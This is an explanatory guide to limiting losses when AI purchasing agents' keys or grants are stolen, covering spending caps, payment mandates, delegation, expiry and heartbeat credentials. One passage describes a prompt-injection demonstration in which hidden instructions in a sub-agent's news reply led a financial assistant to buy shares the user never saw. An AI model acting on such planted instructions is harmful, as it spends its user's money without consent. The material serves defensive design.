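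**Several grants to one key.** The manager may sign a $1,000 grant for office supplies and another for cleaning, both to the same agent key. A thief can use both, so the bound is $2,000, and it grows with every renewal signed before the old grant expires. Base's grants include a field that serves only to distinguish otherwise identical permissions. This is useful for honest customers, but a thief with the key can spend every one of those permissions. Zhu and Wang raise a similar problem with AIP, the identity protocol for agents, which applies its dollar limit to each token and leaves the running total to other software. If an agent passes copies of a token to two helpers, both can spend the same last dollar. In Cui and colleagues' design, all the permissions for one wallet draw on one budget, so issuing another doesn't raise the bound.

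Suppose the firm has 40 purchasing agents, each with its own key and a $1,000 cap. If they run on one server or load the same malicious add-on, a single break-in can expose all 40 keys, and the thief could spend up to $40,000. Halborn warns that companies sometimes give several agents the same key, and that an intruder can move from one agent to its neighbours. Keeping all the keys with one custodian may also expose them together. The firm should group keys that could be exposed together and add up the caps within each group. If all 40 agents pay from the $50,000 account, the total cannot exceed that balance, but the firm can set a much lower combined limit at the bank.

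### Authority that isn't money

A dollar cap does not stop a thief from deleting data. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (August 2026) found 768 leaked keys that still worked and gave full control of a company's Amazon cloud account. Some of them could close the account. Kutscher reports that extortionists now delete their victims' backups from cloud storage so that the victims must either pay or rebuild.

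Zhu and Wang suggest budgets in units other than money, such as 20 changes to a live system or a certain number of disclosures to a named recipient. They keep each budget separate, so that an agent can't convert unspent dollars into extra deletions. A firm can apply the same idea to any key:

1. List everything the key permits, including actions the agent has never taken.
2. Cross out whatever the firm could reverse after a theft, by means that the key cannot reach. A backup that the key can delete does not count.
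3. For each action left, work out how many times a thief could take it during the exposure window, and the worst result of a single one.
4. Set a limit on the count, or remove the permission and have a person approve the action.

The second step needs some care because the type of system doesn't determine whether an action can be reversed. Algithami contrasts irreversible blockchain transactions with reversible calls to web services, using a weather service as the example. But a web call that deletes the only copy of a file is as irreversible as a bitcoin transfer.

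Suppose the firm lets the purchasing agent do three more things:

| Permission | Can the firm undo it? | Most a thief could do in seven hours | Limit to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign contracts of up to $10,000 | Perhaps, after a dispute | 420 contracts, worth $4.2 million | One contract per grant |
| Delete old invoices | Only from a backup out of the key's reach | All of them, with one command | 20 invoices per grant |
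| Read suppliers' bank details | No | Copy the whole list | One supplier per payment |

The account balance may do little to limit losses from contracts, because a thief could sign one for $4.2 million even if the account held less. For the other two permissions, the firm has to count invoices and suppliers, because a thief limited to one command could still delete everything.

### Choosing the limit

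A lower cap reduces the loss from a theft but stops the agent more often. Each time it stops, the manager has to sign a new grant, and a supplier may wait for its money. To weigh these effects, the firm can multiply the loss bound by an assumed yearly chance of theft to get an expected yearly loss, then add the yearly cost of the stops.

In this example, the agent pays invoices worth $100,000 a year, and each stop costs the firm $20 in time and delay. Under a $1,000 cap, the agent stops 100 times a year, which costs $2,000. The table adds the expected loss from theft, using three guesses at its probability. It assumes at most one theft a year, in which the thief takes everything the cap allows.

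| Cumulative cap per grant | Yearly cost of stops | Total if the chance is 0.5% | Total if it is 5% | Total if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,005 | $2,050 | $2,500 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,010 | $1,100 | $2,000 |
| $6,000 | $333 | $363 | $633 | $3,333 |
| $20,000 | $100 | $200 | $1,100 | $10,100 |

In this simple model, the cap with the lowest expected cost is the square root of (yearly spending × cost of a stop ÷ chance of theft). Raising the chance of theft a hundredfold therefore lowers the best cap only tenfold, from $20,000 to $2,000. If a firm guesses 5% and chooses a $6,000 cap, its expected cost is less than twice the minimum even if the true chance is ten times higher or lower.

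This tolerance is helpful because any estimate of the chance is weak. Truffle Security counted 64,024 leaked cloud keys over four years, an unusually large number, and 88% of the 10,616 it retested still worked. But as with the recorded thefts from agents, nobody knows how many keys exist in total, so the count can't be converted into a yearly chance. The chance may also depend on the cap, since a thief has reason to put more effort into stealing a key worth $20,000 than one worth $1,000. The firm should therefore try several values, as in the table, and distrust any choice that depends on one of them being right.

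The legitimate work lost to these stops is easier to measure, and tests on agents suggest the loss can be large. In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) required every action to exactly match a list the user had approved. This blocked all 44 attacks they tried but cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. In a separate comparison, agents completed 9 or 10 more legitimate tasks under a looser setting than under the strictest one, with no harmful action in any of 864 runs. In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) tested a payment system with limits of $10 per request and $100 a day. The limits reduced total spending from $550 to $400 but raised blocked requests from 40 to 70. The test mixed ordinary purchases with deliberate overspending, so some of those refusals were intended.

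Expected loss is also a poor guide when a theft could ruin the firm. At a 0.5% chance of theft a year, an uncapped key to the $50,000 account has an expected annual loss of only $250, but a single theft may put a small firm out of business. The Mexican developers said their bill would bankrupt them. A firm should first rule out any grant whose loss bound it could not survive, then compare the costs of the rest.

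## Writing a grant that limits what the key can do

A grant needs more lines than the caps in the loss calculation. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) recommend testing permissions by checking which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did. The manager can do this on paper by imagining the grant with one line missing.

### Six choices

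| Choice | The purchasing agent's grant | What a thief could do without this line |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Pay invoices from this one account | Anything the bank lets an account holder do, such as changing the phone number for alerts |
| Counterparties | Approved suppliers, each with its account number | Pay himself |
| Per-action cap | $200 | Take the whole $1,000 in one payment |
| Cumulative cap | $1,000 | Make 20 payments of $200, which is $4,000 |
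| Count | 20 payments | Split the $1,000 into thousands of tiny payments, with a bank fee on each |
| Passing authority on | None | Appoint keys of his own, which may outlast the stolen one |

The per-action cap doesn't change the total here, but the thief needs at least five payments to reach it, which gives the firm more chances to notice one.

The bank should refuse anything the grant does not mention. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), a draft standard for such grants, makes refusal the default. It also requires a verifier to refuse a request if it does not recognise a type of limit in the grant, unless the issuer marked that limit as optional. If verifiers skipped unfamiliar limits, a cap would not be enforced when the verifier's software was too old to recognise it.

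The list of counterparties needs account numbers as well as names, since a thief can open an account under a name that resembles a supplier's. The match should be exact. Kroehl's draft compares recipients character by character, so an address that shares only its beginning with an approved one does not match. This matters on blockchains, where thieves generate addresses that look like familiar ones. The agent's key must also not be able to edit the list.

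### Actions that move money indirectly

A thief can sometimes take money with a key that has no permission to send any. In 2022 thieves did this to customers of 3Commas, a company whose bots traded cryptocurrency on people's exchange accounts. Customers gave 3Commas an API key for their account and typically let the key trade but not withdraw. The company at first blamed phishing for the losses, then confirmed in December 2022 that keys had leaked. The thieves had used customers' keys to make bad trades, with themselves on the other side. With invented figures, the method works like this:

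1. The thief buys 100,000 units of an obscure token at 10 cents each, for $10,000.
2. He offers them for sale at 50 cents, a price that no sensible buyer would pay.
3. He uses the stolen key to make the victim's account buy them all, for $50,000.
4. The victim now has tokens worth about $10,000, and the thief withdraws $50,000 from his own account.

The victim loses $40,000 even though the ban on withdrawals holds. A useful limit would restrict the key to heavily traded currencies and refuse any trade far from the market price. The purchasing agent has the same weakness if an approved supplier is dishonest, because a $200 cap allows a $200 payment for a $5 box of paper. The firm can reduce this risk by listing items and prices in the grant.

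Token approvals on Ethereum and similar blockchains are another indirect route. A token owner can approve another address to take up to a stated amount at any time, without the owner signing again. Apps often request the largest amount the field can hold so that the user doesn't have to approve again. If the firm gives its agent's address such an approval, the agent can take the firm's whole balance of that token, including any tokens that arrive next year, because approvals under the basic token standard do not expire.

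If a grant lets the agent approve other addresses to spend from the account, a thief with the key can approve his own address for an unlimited amount. An approval moves no money, so a limit that adds up transfers doesn't count it. Even if the firm then cancels the agent's key, the thief can still empty the account, because the approval belongs to the account and not to the key. A grant should leave approvals out of the permitted actions, or count each one against the limit as if the other address had already spent the full amount.

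### One real grant, line by line

AP2 calls its grants mandates. It is designed on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on limits that other parties check. A user who will be absent during the purchase approves two mandates in advance. The checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate limits how the agent may pay, and it goes to the credential provider (a wallet or similar service that holds the user's card details) and sometimes to the card network.

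Both mandates are "open", which means that they do not yet belong to a particular purchase. Once the agent has found the goods, it signs a closed version of each for that purchase and sends the open and closed versions together. Version 0.2 of AP2 contains a worked example in which an agent buys a pair of limited-edition shoes. The open payment mandate has these lines:

| Line | Value in the example | What it prevents |
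|---|---|---|
| Type | Open payment mandate, version 1 | Use as another kind of mandate |
| Amount range | US dollars, 0 to 20,000 cents | A payment over $200 |
| Allowed payees | One shop, "Demo Merchant" | Payment to anybody else |
| Reference | A hash of the open checkout mandate | Use with a different shopping list |
| cnf (confirmation) | The agent's public key | Use by someone who has the mandate but not the key |
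| iat and exp (start and end) | Two times, 3,600 seconds apart | Use after one hour |

The linked checkout mandate allows one pair of the shoes, from the same shop. In the example, the company that provides the agent signs both mandates to vouch that the user approved them on a screen the agent does not control. A thief with that company's key could sign mandates for any of its users, so AP2 requires the company to keep the key out of the agent's reach.

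The example leaves out two constraints that AP2 defines for repeated purchases. The recurrence constraint sets how often the agent may reuse a mandate and, optionally, how many times. The budget constraint limits the total of all payments. The specification's sample values are monthly payments, a maximum of 12 payments, and a budget of $1,000. A firm that buys supplies every week would need both.

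The firm would also need to check the units and how payments are counted. The specification defines the amount range in cents, yet its sample has a maximum of 100.50, which can't be a whole number of cents. The sample budget is 1,000.00, and the definition gives no unit. If the manager writes 100,000, meaning cents, and the wallet's software reads it as dollars, the $1,000 budget becomes $100,000. The rule for counting payments is also unclear. The check passes while the maximum is at least the number of "current occurrences", so a verifier that counts only earlier payments would allow a thirteenth payment under a limit of 12. Before relying on any grant, the firm should try a payment just over each limit and confirm that the verifier refuses it.

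### The shoe mandate in a thief's hands

A thief who copies the agent's key and stored mandates five minutes after the user approves them can't pay himself, spend more than $200 at once or buy anything except the shoes. He also can't hide the limits. AP2 lets an agent hide parts of a mandate for privacy, such as the other shops on a list, but a merchant must reject a list that shows no shops.

However, the thief can buy the shoes and have the shop send them to his own address. None of the constraints that AP2 defines fixes the delivery address, and the example checkout doesn't include one. AP2 would let a firm define its own constraint for its warehouse, but a verifier must treat an unknown constraint as failed, so shops that had not adopted it would refuse the order. A simpler solution for regular suppliers is to keep the firm's address on file and accept changes only from the manager.

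The thief can also try to buy the shoes again. The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, forbids an agent to present a mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. AP2 also suggests that ordinary code, separate from the language model, check each purchase before signing it, which helps if an attacker tricks the agent. Neither measure stops a thief with a copy of the key, because he uses his own program, which contains neither the rule nor the check.

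Only the other parties can stop the thief. Under AP2's notes on double spending, credential providers, networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. If one of them refuses a second payment, the thief gets one pair of shoes worth $199. If none does and he orders a pair every minute for the remaining 55 minutes, he gets 55 pairs worth $10,945, unless the shop runs out or the card's own limits stop him. AP2 describes the worst-case effects of a bad purchase decision as "strictly bounded", which is true for a thief who can repeat the purchase only if a verifier counts the payments.

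A budget constraint also requires someone to keep a running total of payments. According to its documentation, FARIGATE, a commercial gate that checks AP2 mandates, enforces constraints including payees, amounts and dates. It records the budget and recurrence constraints but does not yet enforce them. If no other party kept a total, a $1,000 budget would not stop a sixth payment of $200. Other verifiers may do better, but a firm should ask its wallet provider who adds up the payments. The firm should also use AP2's constraint on payment instruments to name a single card. The shoe example names no card, so someone with two wallets might have two separate counts.

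These gaps may close as the Agent Payments Protocol develops. Version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent, still has a pre-release number, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the protocol will be developed further by a payments group at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The group's chairs come from Mastercard and Visa.

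### Who keeps the running total

The manager's signature can prove that a grant has a $1,000 limit, but not how much of it is left. Some party has to store the remaining amount, and every verifier has to check it before approving a payment.

On a public blockchain, the program that moves the money can also track how much has been spent. In a smart-contract account, the spending rules are a program on the blockchain, and every computer that checks transactions runs it. The owner can add a session key, a second key that the program accepts only within limits. Safe, a widely used smart-contract account, lets its owners give a delegate an allowance of a given token, which can refill after a set interval. A contract records what the delegate has spent, so a thief with the delegate's key can't exceed the limit or reset the count. But the allowance doesn't restrict who receives the money, so the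 thief can send all of it to himself.

Two proposed Ethereum standards are meant to make such permissions work across different wallets. ERC-7715 defines how an app asks a wallet for a permission. ERC-7710 defines how the recipient of a delegated permission uses it, through a contract called a delegation manager. Neither standard itself tracks total spending. The wallet MetaMask has built a version in which the owner attaches small contracts to a delegation, each of which checks one rule, such as a limit on the total amount of a token spent. A delegation without these contracts gives the recipient control of the whole account, so the owner has to check which ones the wallet attaches.

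Another approach is to put the limits in a token that its holder can only narrow. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of hashes:

1. The service that issues the token runs an identifier and a secret key through a hash function and attaches the result as a tag.
2. A holder who wants to add a limit, such as "only supplier 14", hashes the limit with the current tag as the key. The result replaces the old tag.
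3. When someone presents the token, the service repeats the chain from its own secret and compares the final tags.

Nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards, so a sub-agent that receives the narrowed token can't recover the earlier tag and remove the limit. Biscuits, a later design, use signatures instead, so any verifier with the issuer's public key can check them. Kolhe (2026), who works on AI agents at Okta, points out in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* that the holder of an ordinary OAuth token can't narrow it without going back to the server that issued it. Kolhe adds that no major identity provider supported macaroons or Biscuits natively as of March 2026.

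If an agent gives its helpers narrowed copies of a token but keeps the broad original, a thief who breaks into the agent can still take the original. The tokens also can't keep a running total, so, as with AIP's tokens, each copy can be used to spend the full limit unless the service records spending across all copies.

Kroehl's rules on counting are stricter than AP2's. A service must reject any grant with a required rate limit if it can't keep count, and any single-use grant if it can't track which ones it has received. All the servers of one service must share the record of single-use grants, or a thief could present the same grant to each of them. Other services don't share that record, so a single-use grant for a payment of up to $500 could work once at each service that accepts it, and a thief could spend $5,000 across ten services. The issuer can prevent this by listing only one allowed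 service in the grant.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) puts the count in a proxy, a program that stands between the agent and the services it calls. Each line of a Mandato grant names a tool and the values the agent may give it. It also sets whether a call goes ahead automatically, waits for a person or fails, and it can include a quota, such as a total amount to spend while the grant is valid. The services accept connections only from the proxy, so a thief with the agent's key has to go through it. Because such a quota lasts only as long as its grant, a firm that signs a new grant every morning has a daily cap but no overall one.

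Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi presents a plan for measuring it rather than results. One target is for the proxy to add no more than 5% of a tool's median running time on 95% of automatic calls.

Tong and colleagues have built and tested a stricter count. Their system, AID-Guard, reserves a unit of quota for each approved action before it sends the request. If the reply gets lost, the unit stays reserved, like the unconfirmed payments in Zhu and Wang's scheme. Even when the payment provider confirms that nothing happened, the request could still arrive late, so AID-Guard blocks it before freeing the unit. Otherwise, a thief who could interrupt the connection might get a second payment from one approval.

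Tong and colleagues tested this with 30 races between confirming and cancelling a payment at Stripe, and 10 crashes followed by recovery. None produced a duplicate payment. In another 40 trials across Stripe and a second online service, the system ended one request and issued a replacement, again without duplicates. The system was a prototype, and its protection assumes that every route to the money passes through it. If the firm leaves an ordinary online banking login active for the same account, a thief with that password can bypass the count.

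The bank is the natural place to keep a running total of the purchasing agent's spending, because every payment has to pass through it. The manager should have every grant for the account draw on one budget in the bank's records, as Cui and colleagues' design does for a wallet.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent may hand parts of its work to sub-agents and give each some of its authority. The usual rule is that a sub-agent's grant must be no broader than its parent's. Kroehl's draft requires the sub-agent's actions to be among the parent's, its caps to be no higher and its end date to be no later. Under Racioppi's rules, a call that needs a person's approval also can't become automatic further down the chain.

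These comparisons limit each sub-agent separately, but not what several can do together. Suppose the purchasing agent has a $1,000 budget and gives $600 each to a sub-agent for stationery and a sub-agent for cleaning supplies. Both grants pass the comparison, but together they allow $1,200. Someone who has stolen the parent's key can issue 50 grants of $1,000 to their own keys and, if spending is counted separately for each grant, empty the $50,000 account. Kroehl's draft also limits the depth of delegation, but this does not prevent the theft because all 50 grants are on the same level.

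A firm can fix this by deducting each sub-agent's share from the parent's budget when the parent issues the grant. The second $600 grant would then fail because only $400 would be left. The drawback is that if the stationery sub-agent spends only $50 of its $600, the parent can't use the other $550 until that grant ends.

Alternatively, each payment can count against the parent's total as well as the sub-agent's own. MetaMask's delegations work this way, so a payment by a sub-agent must pass the checks at every level of the chain. This avoids tying up unspent money in a sub-agent's budget, but every verifier has to check the same running total before each payment. That is easy at one bank or on one blockchain, but much harder across 30 online shops.

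Racioppi lists how quotas and delegation interact as one of Mandato's open design questions, and AP2 leaves delegation between agents out of scope. A firm that uses either should have the manager sign each sub-agent's grant, so that a thief with the parent agent's key can't create more grants.

Narrowing a sub-agent's grant also does not stop it from misleading its parent. Kolhe describes a demonstration by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A financial assistant asked a research agent for market news, which the agent returned with hidden instructions. The assistant then bought 10 shares, and the user saw only the news summary. Because the assistant made the purchase with its own authority, only limits on the assistant could have prevented it.

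### Combinations of permitted actions

Two actions that are harmless separately may be harmful together. If the purchasing agent can update suppliers' bank details and also pay suppliers, a thief can replace a supplier's account number with his own and then pay an invoice. The supplier is still on the approved list, and the payment may be well under the cap.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes grants that include forbidden combinations of actions. A gateway outside the agent records the kinds of action taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. It also checks for longer sequences, because an attacker might copy a confidential document to a shared folder before sending it out. Sub-agents inherit their parent's forbidden combinations and can't remove them. Whatever the parent has already used of its budget also counts against theirs.

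Muruaga proves that no sub-agent can reach more than its parent. The proof compares each sub-agent with its parent, as the rules for narrowing grants do, so on its own it does not limit what several sub-agents could do at the same time. Their combined limit depends on whether they share one record of what they have spent.

The following table gives some of the test results, as the share of attacks that succeeded.

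| Simulated attack | Without the gateway's checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (544 prepared cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Doing direct harm (510 prepared cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending money out of a bank account | 75% | 0% |
| Changing the account password | 87.5% | 0% |
| Altering a scheduled payment | 87.5% | 12.5% |

In the prepared cases, Muruaga checked only whether the gateway would refuse the attacker's action. The banking tests inserted the attacker's action directly into a working agent's session after its first legitimate step, so the results do not depend on whether the model would have been tricked. This imitates misuse in place well but theft less exactly, because a thief with the key may not have to join the agent's session.

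Forbidding combinations of actions can't stop the surviving attacks in the 60.4% row, because each needed only one action of a kind the grant allowed, such as a payment to the wrong recipient. Limits on payees and amounts have to stop those. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

The checks added less than a millisecond to each decision, but they blocked some legitimate tasks. In the banking tests, the agent completed 68.8% of its legitimate tasks without the gateway and 50.0% with it, or 58.8% if a simulated person could approve actions that needed confirmation. Across all four simulated workplaces, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 with the simulated approvals. Many ordinary tasks involve reading something and then sending something, so a rule against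 that sequence will stop some of them.

The gateway keeps its history for only one session, and Muruaga acknowledges that an attack split across two sessions gets through. A thief could change the supplier's account number on Monday and pay the invoice on Tuesday. The purchasing firm should therefore attach the rule to the supplier's record, so that the bank refuses to pay any account number changed in the past two weeks until the manager confirms it. The grant is safer still if it doesn't let the agent edit bank details. Suppliers rarely change banks, and the manager can make that change in office hours.

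## Choosing how long a grant lasts

A grant with tight caps and a short list of suppliers is still dangerous if a thief has months to use it. An end date limits that time even if nobody reports the theft, which can take weeks to discover, because the bank checks the date against its own clock. A one-hour grant gives a thief at most an hour, or half an hour on average if the theft is equally likely at any moment in that hour.

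Expiry doesn't limit the damage if the thief can obtain a new grant or if the verifier doesn't enforce the expiry date. Both problems are harder to solve than choosing how long a grant lasts.

### Starting from the length of the task

Suppose the purchasing agent pays the day's invoices at 9 p.m. every day and needs about 20 minutes. With a grant that runs from 9:00 to 9:30, the key can move money for only half an hour a day. If the manager instead signs the grant at 5 p.m. and it takes effect at once, a thief gets four extra hours. AP2 likewise advises the shortest expiry that works.

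A grant that ends too early leaves a task half done. If a slow connection stretches the run to 35 minutes, some suppliers go unpaid until the manager signs again. The firm should time a few weeks of runs and base the grant's end time on the slowest one, not the average.

In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Artis (2026) tries to measure the risk from grants that outlast their tasks. In the example, 100 agents finish each task in two minutes but hold tokens that last 15 minutes, "across 1,000 daily cycles". Each token therefore works for 13 minutes after its task has ended. Artis concludes that this adds up to 21,666 agent-hours a day in which stolen credentials would still be valid for finished work.

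That total is correct only if every agent completes 1,000 tasks a day (13 minutes × 1,000 × 100). But at two minutes per task, an agent that never pauses can complete only 720 a day, which gives 15,600 hours. If the 1,000 cycles are the total for all the agents, the answer is about 217 hours.

A firm may find it more useful to know how many leftover tokens work at any one moment, since those are what a thief would find. Dividing by 24 hours gives 650 leftover tokens in the busiest case and about nine in the other. With the five-minute tokens that Artis recommends as a default, the 650 would fall to 150. Some would remain because the issuer sets the end time in advance and can't know exactly when a task will finish. To end a token with its task, the issuer has to revoke it, and Artis allows up to 30 seconds for the revocation to spread.

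### What a short life costs

An agent that works around the clock needs a new grant each time the last one expires. If the manager signed hourly grants by hand, at the $20 assumed earlier for each stop, they would cost $480 a day. A firm can instead use an issuer, a program that automatically signs short grants within limits that the manager has approved once. The issuer then has to be running whenever a grant needs replacing.

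The table compares grant lifetimes for a purchasing agent that works around the clock and renews each grant halfway through its life. The figures are for a hypothetical thief who makes one $200 payment a minute, cannot renew the grant, and faces no cap on total spending.

| Life of each grant | Renewals a day | Most a thief could take | Issuer outage that could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 576 | $1,000 | Over 2.5 minutes |
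| 15 minutes | 192 | $3,000 | Over 7.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 48 | $12,000 | Over 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 2 | $50,000 | Over 12 hours |

Renewing grants takes little computation, since a computer can sign 576 of them in well under a minute. Outages are the bigger problem, because if the issuer were down for two hours, an agent using the settings in any of the first three rows would stop. That may not matter for an agent that handles invoices, since most can wait until morning, but it would for one that buys electricity by the hour.

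A cumulative cap makes the length of a grant matter less. If the bank enforces a $1,000 cap across all renewals, a thief can take no more than $1,000 however long each grant lasts, so a one-day grant is little riskier than a five-minute one. Short grants are most valuable for permissions that no cap covers well, such as reading suppliers' bank details, and when the firm doubts that anyone is tracking total spending.

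### When the thief can renew too

To renew a grant, the agent shows the issuer a credential such as a refresh token or a password. If that credential sits in the same folder as the signing key, a thief who copies the folder can keep renewing for as long as the agent could. Some issuers accept a renewal request signed with the signing key itself. In that case the thief needs only the key, and a five-minute grant gives no more protection than a permanent one.

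Renewing a grant may also help a thief. If the manager signs a new grant every day for the same key, someone who copied that key on Monday can use Tuesday's grant. He needs a copy of the grant, but firms don't keep grants secret, and the bank may already have it on file. The firm should therefore replace the key each time it renews the grant.

Renewal from a separate machine can do both jobs:

1. Shortly before a grant expires, the issuer, which runs on a machine the agent can't reach, opens a connection to the agent's machine.
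2. A small program there creates a new key pair and hands over the public half.
3. The issuer signs a grant for the new key, with the old limits and whatever remains of the budget.
4. The agent switches to the new key, and the old key stops working when its grant ends.

The agent never holds anything it could use to request a grant, so a thief who copies its files once gets a key that stops working on schedule. This arrangement doesn't stop an intruder who stays on the agent's machine, because he can copy each new key as it appears.

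South describes a related method that companies already use for ordinary software. SPIRE, a system that gives programs short-lived identities and renews them automatically, verifies a program by checking the infrastructure it runs on. The thief's own computer would fail that check even if he had copied every file. South points out that the method relies on the firm knowing and controlling the infrastructure, so it is a poor fit for an agent that must prove its identity to outside companies.

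If a thief does manage to renew a grant, the issuer can still limit the damage by capping the grant's total life. Artis's design does this by limiting the number of renewals, so a five-minute grant with at most 11 renewals ends within an hour, whoever requests them. After that, the manager has to approve a new grant.

The other rule is that renewal never widens a grant. Artis allows a renewed token to have the same permissions or fewer. If a grant allows spending, the rule also has to cover the total spent, so every renewed grant should draw on the account's single budget.

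### Counting operations instead of minutes

A time limit restrains a fast program much less than a slow one. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, multiplies the thief's speed by the credential's lifetime, much as the loss bound does. In 60 seconds, a thief clicking once a second could carry out 60 operations, while a program making 10,000 requests a second could carry out 600,000.

South proposes credentials that allow a fixed number of operations, because time-based expiry works poorly for fast agents. A thief who steals a credential for 50 operations can perform at most 50, however fast they work.

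Parakhin tested the idea in a computer simulation that divided time into ticks. One simulated agent, which copied sales records, made 100 requests per tick. The issuer revoked the agent's credential at tick 0, and the simulation counted the requests that still succeeded over the next 120 ticks.

| How the credential stops working | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| It expires after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
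| The agent checks every 23 ticks whether it is still valid | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| The issuer notifies the agent at once, and the message takes 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| It allows 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

The agent worked at a constant speed, so all ten runs gave the same numbers. The simulation included no thief and no real service, so the results confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about real systems. The 120-fold gap between the first row and the last also depends on the settings, because a credential for 6,000 operations would have done no better than the timed one. The second row assumes a network delay of one tick, but the scenario's delay is five, which would make the limit 2,800.

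Counting helped much less when the agents were slow. In another scenario, ten simulated bank agents each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick. The timed credential allowed about 30 unauthorised operations on average, and the counted one about 32, with much more variation between runs. A slow agent takes a long time to use up its count. If the purchasing agent pays five invoices a day, a 50-payment grant with no end date would last ten days, giving the thief that long to use it. The firm should set both limits and end the grant when either is reached.

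All these figures count from revocation, which happens only after somebody has noticed the problem. Until then, an agent that uses up its 50 operations can get another 50 from the issuer, and so can a thief who is able to renew the grant. Parakhin's limit of 50 therefore doesn't cap the damage from an unnoticed theft unless the firm also protects renewal.

Limiting a credential to a set number of operations also adds overhead. A 50-operation credential needs an extra trip to the issuer for 2% of operations, and a 10-operation credential for 10%. Parakhin finds that below five operations, the overhead approaches that of notifying every agent immediately. An operation limit also doesn't restrict how much harm each operation does, so the grant still needs its caps on amounts.

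The verifier has to keep the count. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps it and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero, but a thief running his own program can ignore that limit.

A limit of 50 operations is easy to enforce when one bank is the only verifier. If several shops count separately, each would allow the full 50, and single-use grants have the same problem. A central counter would fix this, but no shop could accept the grant during an outage of the counter. The issuer could instead divide the 50 operations among the shops in advance, but then the agent couldn't use one shop's leftover operations at another.

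Time limits avoid this difficulty. Every shop has a clock, and the clocks agree closely enough without the shops ever communicating.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

The off switch for an agent usually depends on a message reaching every verifier. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, reverses this, so that a credential stops working unless a supervising program keeps confirming it. The design is for a parent agent that hands work to child agents. In the example, the parent could be a control program on the firm's finance server, and the purchasing agent would be its child. The scheme works as follows:

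1. The parent creates the child's key and issues a credential that names the child's public key and links it to the parent's own heartbeat key. The bank stores the public half of the heartbeat key in advance.
2. Every ten seconds the parent signs a heartbeat, a short message containing the number of the current ten-second period, and sends it to the child.
3. When the child wants to pay, the bank sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat.
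4. The bank checks by its own clock that the heartbeat is no more than three periods old. It also checks the parent's signature, the link between parent and child, and the child's signature.
5. To stop the child, the firm shuts down the parent. The last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and the bank starts refusing payments without having received any message.

The child can continue for at most the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any error in the bank's clock. With a 30-second maximum age and ten-second heartbeats, that is 40 seconds if the clocks agree. The extra ten seconds arise because a heartbeat is valid during its own ten-second period and the three after it. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. When the verifier's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the window grew to 70 seconds.

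Deochake also ran the scheme with five working agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. After the parent was shut down, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls to their tools in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. Agents with heartbeats, set to a 20-second limit, made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and then none.

The scheme does not cover theft of the parent's heartbeat key. A thief with that key can keep signing valid heartbeats until the firm tells every verifier to stop trusting the key. Deochake therefore recommends keeping it in secure hardware.

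The scheme also doesn't detect theft. When Deochake gave an attacker a child's key and its current heartbeat, the attacker and the real agent both worked normally while the parent was running. The 40 seconds start only when someone shuts the parent down, so if it takes two weeks to notice the theft, the heartbeats barely limit the damage.

A partial exception is a thief who has only the child's key and can't get new heartbeats. He is shut out within 40 seconds even if nobody notices the theft. It would be unwise to rely on this because heartbeats aren't secret. The parent may broadcast them, and the child includes one in every proof it sends. Deochake suggests cutting off a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats, but the published algorithm gives all of a parent's children the same heartbeat, so a thief with that child's key could use one he got from another child.

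Because the window is short, the bank refuses even the real agent if no heartbeat arrives for 40 seconds. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats caused 0.15% of legitimate requests to fail, so occasional losses matter little, but a longer break in the connection blocks every request. The parent can prepare for a planned break by signing heartbeats ahead of time. If it hands over an hour's worth, though, shutting it down may not take effect for an hour, unless the firm can reach the verifiers and replace the heartbeat key.

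### A key that worked after its end date

None of these limits helps if verifiers keep accepting a key after its end date. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the group forged tokens with a signing key Microsoft had created in 2016 to issue tokens for consumer email accounts.

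Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. According to *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, the key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021. But applications checked a token's signature against lists of trusted keys that Microsoft published, and the old key stayed on those lists until the summer of 2023, so the expiry date had no effect for more than two years.

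The Board traces this to a major cloud outage in 2021, which was linked to Microsoft's process for replacing its consumer signing keys. Microsoft had replaced the keys by hand, and infrequently, but after the outage it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no system to alert staff that a key was getting old. Any firm whose renewals sometimes fail will be similarly tempted to switch them off, because an outage is visible at once while an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it.

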